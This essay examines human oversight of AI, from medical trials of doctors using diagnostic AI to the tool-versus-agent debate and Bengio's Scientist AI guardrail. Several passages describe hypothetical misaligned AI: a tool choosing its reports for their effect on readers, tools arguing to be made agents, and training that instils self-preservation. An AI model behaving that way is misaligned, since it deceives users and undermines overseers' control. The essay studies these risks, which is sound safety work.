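More recent trials have mostly found that doctors do better with AI than without it, especially when the researchers organise how the two work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, some members of the 2024 team tested a new procedure on the same six cases. A doctor and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 doctors averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85 per cent when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either score for doctors using AI.

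When the AI went second, the doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This suggests that a good procedure helps doctors recognise good advice. But neither group scored higher than the AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI's advice.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than its designers intended. They had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but in a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. If an AI has read the doctor's answer first, agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

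How much a language model helps doctors varies with the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 did better at decisions about treatment and testing than those without it. But MedPage Today (2026) reports a rheumatology trial in which a language model cleared by European regulators saved doctors time without making them more accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled such studies and found that doctors with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

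In some of the new trials, doctors also had to collect the facts themselves. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The cases were deliberately hard, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

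The same trial offers a rare measurement of how often doctors and the assistant make the same mistake, because the assistant also produced suggestions in consultations where the doctor could not see them. In those consultations, when the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 38.8 per cent of the time. Both had the same conversation to work from, so a question the doctor failed to ask could mislead both. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time. They may have relied on it too much, but the difference was not statistically significant.

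The largest test with real patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treated the patients. About half of the officers had an AI system that checked their notes and raised a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful. Officers with the system recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of their patients and 2.0 per cent of the others, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers.

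Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered the AI's advice safe and appropriate in 918 of them, neutral in 40 and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers rejected the advice 232 times. Even if those rejections included all 82 cases of neutral or bad advice, the other 150, or about 65 per cent, dismissed advice that the experts thought good. The experts judged the officers' response justified in only 28.4 per cent of all the alerts. A few of the rejections may have been more justified than they appear, since an officer who had seen the patient could have had reasons that weren't in the notes. Still, the review is the best available evidence on overrides in ordinary practice, and it suggests that most of them were mistakes.

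### Where people and machines together do better

People and AI together have sometimes been more accurate than either alone. Autor and Manyika cite a 2025 study in PNAS with 2,133 written cases, in which combining doctors' diagnoses with those of five AI models gave the most accurate results. The doctors and models made their diagnoses separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to overrule a machine. Combining the diagnoses helped because the doctors and models made different mistakes. A checker who is less accurate overall can therefore be useful, if somebody combines the answers by a sensible rule instead of letting the checker choose between them.

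Breast screening is the best-tested case of a different arrangement. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or by radiologists with AI support. As Sánchez reports, the AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. They did not increase the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added, but the AI was plainly still useful with them involved.

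Sánchez suggests that this works because a radiologist can check a marked area of an image just by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis of a puzzling illness takes much the same reasoning as making one, and a weak chess player has the same difficulty in recognising an engine's blunder. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

### Accepting the machine's mistakes

A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and approve a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. To measure it, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion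 was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a cancer. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at images with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them.

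These experiments contained far more errors than a working system would make, and nobody's health depended on the answers. They show that skilled people can fail to catch a machine's mistakes, but not how often this happens in a hospital. However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that they were simply copying the AI's assessments. In one study, wrong advice made doctors less accurate by about the same amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert, so the problem is not limited to machines.

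It is unclear how much training would remedy this. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received either ordinary advice from a language model or advice with serious errors planted in it. Those who received the planted errors reasoned less well. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

If a doctor approves everything that a 99 per cent accurate machine proposes, the patients get 99 per cent accuracy with or without the approval, so the doctor's control is only nominal. Telling such doctors to be more sceptical would make their control more effective, in the sense that their decisions would change what happens. But unless they could tell which proposals were wrong, most of the changes would be for the worse.

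### Skills that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which discussed industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it, then leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator no longer practises the job, and people are bad at watching for rare events. If the machine makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the supervisor has no sound basis for judging when to reject them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

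Autor and Manyika illustrate this with Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The crew, startled and out of practice at flying by hand, put an otherwise sound aircraft into a stall, from which they could have recovered with a known technique. Autor and Manyika prefer tools such as the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight but leaves the pilot to fly the plane and so keep the skill.

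There is little direct evidence of this in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

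The study was observational, so doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or some longer trend could explain the fall, and that three months is too short to tell whether it lasts. Some critics suggested workload as the cause, because the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI. A drop of six points would matter to patients if it were real, but the current evidence only justifies running a better study.

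Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, their patients were not necessarily worse off overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, a gain larger than the Polish doctors' apparent loss. The loss would matter when the system was down or a hospital wanted to stop using it. Doctors could still switch the AI off, but their patients would then get worse care than before the doctors adopted it. Regular practice without AI would limit the loss, though some patients would get less accurate care during that practice.

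### What written cases leave out

In August 2026 some of the critics of human approval went much further. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone would probably soon outperform doctors, whether or not the doctors used AI, at five cognitive tasks, including taking a history and choosing tests. They made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Their evidence includes the 92 per cent result from the 2024 trial and a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, against 15.9 per cent for doctors on a subset of those cases.

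Some of these comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, but Medical Economics notes that the doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in autonomous care, according to epocrates. However, many of the models in their evidence are out of date, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

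Goh and colleagues rejected the idea that their trial supported diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had chosen and summarised the facts before GPT-4 received them, so the trial did not test skill at interviewing a patient or deciding what to look for. A real patient may fail to mention a drug, misdescribe a pain or look much sicker than the notes suggest.

A machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to when a doctor should defer to it if the doctor has noticed something missing from the patient's notes. Suppose the machine is right about 99 per cent of patients with complete notes, but only half of those whose notes lack an important fact. A doctor who has noticed that fact and is right 75 per cent of the time will be right in three quarters of their disagreements about such patients. But the doctor could also add the fact to the notes and ask the machine again. This makes the doctor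 valuable for examining the patient, but not necessarily for judging the final answer. AI still cannot feel an abdomen, but it may come to do part of the examination as well. In one study that Emanuel and colleagues cite, AI got more favourable ratings than doctors for taking a medical history.

Defenders of the doctor's role also argue that some medical choices are not about accuracy. An operation may offer a longer life at the risk of lasting pain, and no diagnostic score settles whether a particular patient should accept it. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines AI that performs every specified task flawlessly, and argues that people would still have to decide which purposes it should serve and would still need to be able to question and refuse its results. This seems right, but in medicine those purposes are the patient's. The argument supports the doctor's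 control only if doctors are good at finding out what patients want, which tests on written cases do not measure either.

Better decisions may also fail to improve health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's authors, who explains that many primary-care patients recover with little treatment, so even better reasoning may barely change outcomes. High scores on difficult cases, whether a doctor's or a machine's, are therefore limited evidence that patients will be healthier.

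A final defence of the doctor's check is that a flaw in a widely used system can affect far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, and thousands of doctors checking the system separately might be expected to notice it. They did not notice the flaws in the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers finally tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from them how well a system performs across a population.

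People found the fault by comparing the program's warnings with what had happened to thousands of patients. This kind of check works even when the machine is a better diagnostician than any person, because the outcomes show which diagnoses were right. People can also test a system this way before it goes into use. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an AI system that detects eye disease from images met accuracy targets agreed in advance with the US regulator, without a specialist reading the images at the point of care. Doctors do not have to approve each result, but people chose the disease and set the required accuracy, and they can withdraw the system if it falls below that level.

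## AI that only advises: Karnofsky's 2012 proposal and what was built instead

A diagnostic AI that suggests an illness and leaves the decision to a doctor only gives advice. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that artificial general intelligence work the same way. He made the proposal in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected general AI to act on its own and wanted to work out safe goals for it first. A reader reposted the relevant passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

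Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by features such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings or ignore the advice. He argued that the program has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to maximise anything by getting him to drive a certain way.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given a fixed set of data, D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A in a form the user can understand, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would score well on P.

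If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this, and concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence by its nature involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

Karnofsky anticipated that a tool might need to act to collect data. He answered that the tool could tell people what data it needed and why, and that once particular steps had proved reliable, people could let it take them without review. This process could turn a tool into an agent, because a program that no longer needs review for any step can act without waiting for approval.

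His design does well on most of the four tests. A person chooses P, nothing happens until a person acts, and whoever acts can answer for the result. But that person may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Plans that people cannot judge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky that summer in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that Google Maps is a misleading model for a machine that plans better than people in every field. Such a machine could not check every possible plan, so its answer would depend on both its search method and its user's request. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 30 years and much new mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A machine that could improve on results like this would have to do original research and write its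 own programs. It would work internally much like an agent, even if it only displayed the answer.

Displaying the answer in a useful way is also hard. If a chess computer advises a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted. This is less serious when they can test the result, as a laboratory could by making the protein and trying it on cells, but a 20-year plan for a national economy can't be tested that way.

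Yudkowsky borrowed another example from a reader, in which someone asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which would remove the disease at no cost.

This can happen only if the machine chooses its report for its effect on the reader. Suppose a charity asks how to get more people in a district vaccinated. One program predicts 900 vaccinations from mobile clinics and 400 from leaflets, and displays those numbers. It gains nothing by exaggerating. Another program compares possible reports by how many vaccinations would follow from each. If the charity's director dislikes mobile clinics, this program will do better by its own measure if it tells her they would lead to 2,000 vaccinations. Karnofsky was describing the first kind of program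 and Yudkowsky was warning about the second, so their dispute is largely about which kind developers would build. Karnofsky's instructions don't settle this, because a "user-friendly" summary needs some standard of what makes a summary good. If developers reward a machine whenever people like its explanations, they push it towards choosing reports for their effect.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the summary was "nearly the entirety of the problem". In *Tools versus agents*, he pointed out that a real plan would consist of steps such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, so people would have to choose between plans by their summaries. Comparing sample summaries wouldn't help them find a good way of summarising, because they wouldn't know what each summary left out.

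Armstrong found one protection in the design. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one by one, but a tool would need human help, and its helpers would stop after the first deaths. A tool that accounted for this would favour plans that people would not want to stop, at least until it was too late. Armstrong judged such a tool slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much". This pessimism again depends on the program predicting how people will respond. If the program assumed that people would follow the whole plan, disguising the plan would serve no purpose.

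In July 2014 Armstrong added a simpler argument in *Tools want to become agents*. When somebody asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself. It may be the most capable thing its owner has, so for many goals the best plan will be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." A less explicit plan might just lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

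The argument requires the program to be capable, but not to want anything, despite what the paper's title suggests. Letting Google Maps drive is a bad plan if it can't steer, but letting software drive is good advice once it drives better than its passenger. If AI systems outperformed people at every important task, the same would be true of almost every task, and a tool that ranked the options accurately would usually rank letting it do the task first.

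One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent that carried on for ever. Someone pointed out in another comment that telling a program to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. The owner can still refuse the plan, so Armstrong's argument shows only that owners who want the best results will have a reason to stop using the machine as a mere adviser, not that a tool would escape control.

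### The cost of waiting for approval

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval. He argued that people notice the programs that make suggestions, but most programs just act, because getting human advice takes too much effort or adds too little.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made a general economic argument of this. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole process gains when part of it gets faster. Suppose that human approval takes a share h of the total time, and that everything else becomes k times as fast. Then

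speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

However fast the program becomes, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/h, where h is the fraction of the original time taken by human approval. In Gwern's example, a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. If approval took 10 per cent of the time, the limit would be tenfold.

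The pressure to drop the approval grows as the machine improves. Take a job that needs 90 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human checking:

| Machine's work | Human check | Total time | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 times |

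At first the owner gains little by dropping the check. But once the machine needs only a minute, an owner who keeps the check takes 11 times as long as a competitor who has dropped it. Gwern adds that the check is worth less by then, just as human corrections to chess engines became less valuable once the engines had improved. Customers also usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it. Drivers, for example, ask for directions because they want to reach a destination, and many would be happy not to drive at all.

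The law is about delay, but a firm that cares mainly about volume can hire more checkers. Each job would still wait 10 minutes, but many could be checked at once. The gain from dropping the check also depends on what else holds up the work. If a drug trial takes three years and a committee needs a week to approve it, h is about 0.6 per cent, and abolishing the committee would save almost no time. The pressure is therefore greatest in fields such as trading, software and air combat, where the machine can finish in seconds or minutes and only the human slows it down. Even there, people can set limits in advance without approving each action. Gwern accepts that laws or the fear of rare disasters may slow or prevent a move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

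### Whether agents learn better

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because learning and reasoning partly consist of choosing what to do next. A program may have to choose which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from or how to design its own network. A program that learns from results how to make these choices should do better than one whose designers fixed them in advance.

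A program can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. It would need on the order of 1,000 results from tests at random temperatures, but only 10 if it could always test the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results with the same pattern.

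A program that cannot choose its own actions sometimes learns very little. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains few or no successes to learn from. An arm makes progress if it can try the best method it has found so far and then improve on it. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional strength. It then became superhuman by playing against itself.

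But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. A program that chooses where to look in an image does not act on the world. Neither did Samuel's checkers program when it played against itself, nor AlphaGo, which also learned by playing but only produced moves. Karnofsky's tool could do all of this and leave every decision to its user. The argument counts against his design only when a program has to act outside the computer to learn, for example by heating the material. Even then, a person could carry out each test the program proposed. The learning would be slower, so in these cases Gwern's argument about intelligence largely reduces to the one about delay.

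Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can match or exceed tools. An agent can choose to display an answer and do nothing else, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, and A the set open to an agent, then T is part of A and

best score in A ≥ best score in T

Gwern limits the claim to agents that have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and that look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

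The proof is valid, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool on a single score. It doesn't show that anyone can train that agent or that the agent would be worth its cost. It also doesn't show that the agent would be safe, unless the score includes every kind of damage its owner cares about. If the score leaves something out, an agent with a wider choice of actions has more ways to raise the score by sacrificing what was left out. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, scored well on output at the expense of things the score didn't include. By Gwern's reasoning, an employee who can spend the firm's money freely will do at least as well as one who needs a signature, because the freer employee can always choose to ask. Most firms still require the signature because they can't be sure that an employee will use that freedom well.

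Gwern's best examples against Karnofsky are systems that only give advice. So many drivers follow Google Maps that its recommendations change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Google also has reasons to adjust the program to increase use and advertising revenue, and Gwern calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden goal. YouTube's recommendation system is stronger evidence for him. It only displays videos, and the viewer decides what to watch. Engineers retrained it to account for the later effects of its recommendations. Minmin Chen of Google, lead author on the paper about the method, called the result YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. She said the system could now "lead the users toward a different state".

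YouTube's system thus resembles the vaccination program that chooses its reports for their effects. It only displays a list, so Karnofsky's rule against execution would allow it. People at YouTube still set its aim, but a viewer who uses the system as a tool may not know what it is.

### Bounded services and a forklift

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected people to keep control in a different way. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could, including improving AI, without any one system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. Gwern lists the report as an opposing view, which holds that narrow tools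 will outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

Drexler's model avoids much of the problem of delay. A service can act at full speed within its task, and people decide which tasks to commission and what to do with the results. The model protects people as long as the tasks stay small enough for somebody to judge each result and how the results fit together. "Design this circuit" is a bounded task, but "run this company" is barely bounded. Competition gives customers a reason to hand over larger tasks, because dividing up the work and combining the results also takes human time.

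Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, separated intelligence from agency in another way. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he argued that a language model such as OpenAI's GPT is a general problem-solver whose intelligence any agent can use, whether a person or another AI. If prompted to act as an agent, the model can "play one on TV", but he did not think this made it one. A reader of the reposted version summarized part of his argument as saying that tool AI doesn't necessarily become agentic.

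Barak argues, based on where the computing power goes, that agents and tools specialise in different things and need not compete. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. He estimated that this stage took 99.9 per cent of the computation behind models like GPT-3.5, with a light adapter added afterwards to make a chatbot. A predictor gets a correction at every word, whereas an agent may have to finish a long task before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

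Barak's main conclusion was that if many agents can use the same AI model, which he compared to a forklift, a world of competing agents is more likely than one that a single agent dominates. He added that such a world might be no safer. He did not claim that people would always stay in the loop, or that nobody would build agents. For control, who uses the model matters more than how much of the work it does. A program can use the same model that advises a person to decide what to do next, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

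### What the companies built

The first widely used general systems were close to what Karnofsky had described. GPT-3, released in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could discuss almost any subject, but they only produced text, and people decided what to do with it. Karnofsky had predicted this a decade earlier, when most well-known AI researchers, as Yudkowsky pointed out, had other ideas about how to make advanced AI safe.

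Karnofsky was right about the form of these systems but mostly wrong about how they would work. He expected a program that scored possible actions in a separate step and let its user see how it had reached its recommendation. A language model predicts one word at a time, through calculations that its developers struggle to interpret. Advice and action are also less separate than he thought. Gwern writes that he had considered agent-like behaviour in tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

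Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He had listed understanding what the user wants among the parts of Karnofsky's design that nobody knew how to build. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a discussion from April 2023, one commenter wrote that ChatGPT mostly interprets requests with common sense, and expected that a robot built on such a model could fill a cauldron without flooding the room. Filling a cauldron was a stock example of an order that a machine might take too literally. That part of the problem proved easier than Yudkowsky had suggested. His doubts about checking have held up better. Gwern reports that the people who rate answers to train OpenAI's models are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers.

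Another commenter in 2023 gave Karnofsky credit for foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Early agents were unreliable, but in 2025 the leading companies began to sell agents as major products. In January, OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In February, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, which writes and runs software, and in the spring OpenAI introduced its own software agent, Codex. That December, Anthropic said Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within six months of its general release.

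As late as September, Grey and Segerie (2025) wrote in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that current systems "work as tools" because they answer single prompts and do not keep objectives between interactions. This described chatbots fairly but no longer fitted the coding products. Grey and Segerie also expected economic incentives to favour systems that pursue a goal without constant supervision. By early 2026, according to *45 Thoughts About Agents*, all the AI news seemed to be about agents, and people who praised new models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were using them to power agents. The essay also reports that companies selling software by subscription had lost more than $1 trillion in market value because investors feared that coding agents would make their products obsolete. Claude Code's revenue is better evidence that customers wanted agents, since share prices reflect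 what investors expect.

Gwern's economic argument therefore held up well in software, where Amdahl's law predicts the strongest pressure to use agents. But agents have not completely replaced AI that only advises. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and anyone who types a question and reads the answer is still using AI roughly as Karnofsky proposed. Researchers are also still pursuing the idea of a much more capable system that only advises, and Yoshua Bengio is now trying to build one.

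The evidence on whether agents learn better is more mixed. Gwern wrote that a tool limited to a fixed set of data "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". Yet language models gained their unusual breadth from fixed collections of text, as Barak's account would predict. Developers later relied more on learning from action. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company trains its Codex models together with the instructions and tools that let them act. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as the model's initial training. Barak's figure of 99.9 per cent is no longer a reliable guide to how developers divide the computation, although they still build on the large predictor.

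Karnofsky had also considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their competitors. He imagined a programmer who ignored caution out of shortsighted greed, and he thought security measures should stop such people. Competition did matter, but the change came through ordinary product development. Developers let a chatbot read a user's files, then edit them, then run commands. Claude Code normally needs the user's approval for many of these steps, but users can turn off many of the approval requests. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post had asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small addition seemed like a good idea.

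*45 Thoughts About Agents* describes how its author took up programming again because Claude Code is now good enough to use without editing the code, "or even looking at" it. Reading every line an agent writes will soon take up most of the time spent on a project, so skipping it can save a lot of time. The risk of not reading the code may be reasonable for a small program, because its owner can run it and see whether it does what they wanted. But a program that passes this test can still contain a security flaw, which the owner may discover only after somebody else has exploited it.

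## Two plans to keep superhuman AI a tool: Scientist AI and Keep the Future Human

Karnofsky thought advanced AI would be a mere adviser by default, but within three years of ChatGPT's release companies were selling agents. Two newer plans assume that a highly capable system will stay a tool only if people make sure of it. Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that predicts the consequences of actions and has no goals of its own. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wants governments to stop companies from building systems that people could not control. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), he calls this closing the gates.

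Neither plan relies on the conceptual claim that a machine cannot have ends of its own. *Keep the Future Human* dismisses that idea as "absolute nonsense" in its background chapter. According to its executive summary, Aguirre aims to keep AI a tool and prevent it from becoming a second intelligent species.

### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. They trace the danger in agents to two standard ways of training them. A model that imitates people may acquire human drives such as self-preservation. A model rewarded for results may also acquire a drive for self-preservation, because staying switched on improves its chance of achieving almost any goal. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its observations.

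The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and a separate part answers questions by working out what those theories imply. If some plausible theories imply that a harvest will fail and others that it won't, the system should weigh them all and report, say, a 70 per cent chance of failure. Its probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the events it rates at 70 per cent happen. Neither part chooses actions, and training does not reward either part for what happens after it answers.

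Scientists could use Scientist AI to form hypotheses and plan experiments, and AI researchers could use it to work out how to build superintelligence more safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents. Whenever an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would calculate the probability of a particular kind of harm, and software would block the action if the probability exceeded a limit. The human supervisor would define the harm and set the limit in advance. A supervisor less capable than the agent would then have a checker about as capable as the agent.

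### From data to an answer

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the design. The original proposal contained no equations, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design's central part formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call this part disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its answers.

Training starts with data labelled to separate claims from facts. If a drug company announces that its drug prevents strokes, the data records only that the company said so, and when and where. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are recorded as facts. The predictor must also estimate whether each recorded claim is true. It should learn to treat what people say about the drug as evidence, rather than learning to produce what they would say, as an ordinary language model does.

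A neural network, the predictor, learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly would mean starting with a broad range of possible explanations, favouring the simpler ones, and weighting each by how well it accounts for the data. Nobody can do this for questions about the whole world, so the network has to approximate. A second model, the explainer, can propose statements that bear on a question. The predictor estimates how probable they are and combines the results, and the user can inspect the statements along with the answer.

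The most important rule is that training must not reward or select a predictor because of what happens, or what somebody hopes will happen, when people use its answers. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about programs that choose reports for their effect, because exaggerating to get a result would no longer raise a program's score. Developers may later add the observed consequences of an answer to the training data for a new version, but only as further facts for it to explain.

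Suppose that a health ministry is considering whether to fund a new drug for people over 75 (the numbers here are invented). The explainer proposes the statement that the drug cuts strokes in this group by at least a fifth. Before a recent trial, the data made this one-third probable. The trial's results were four times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false, so

probability that the statement is true = (4 × 1/3) / (4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) = 2/3

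The company's announcement changes little, because companies praise drugs that work and drugs that don't. The ministry's question is whether funding the drug would prevent at least 1,000 strokes within three years. If the predictor puts the chance at 80 per cent when the statement is true and 20 per cent when it is false, it returns

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6

The answer goes first to the scaffold, the code that surrounds the predictor and decides what to release. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of a harm that people have specified, compared with withholding it. Here the harm might be a panic in which thousands of patients stop taking their current medicine. The measure is the change in log-odds:

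ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₁ is the probability of the panic if the scaffold releases the answer and p₀ is the probability if it does not. If p₀ is 1 per cent and p₁ is 1.2 per cent, the change is about 0.18. With a limit of 0.5, the ministry gets its answer. If p₁ were 3 per cent, the change would be about 1.1 and the scaffold would return no prediction.

The minister then decides. She cannot tell from the 60 per cent figure whether preventing 1,000 strokes is worth the price, and she may refuse the drug or ask about another. The system looks like a good tool by the four tests, for the same reasons as Karnofsky's adviser, and she can check the explainer's statements.

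### What the safety theorem proves

Perfect training would produce exactly the posterior. Real training stops short of that, and it might stop at a predictor that underestimates harm in just the cases where this lets a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. They sort possible predictors into bands with similar training scores, and prove that at every stage of training

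probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. If R were one in a million and C were 50, the probability would be at most one in 20,000.

The proof takes only a few lines, because if the dangerous share is at most C × R in every band, it is at most C × R overall. It is harder to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but do not prove it, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either in practice.

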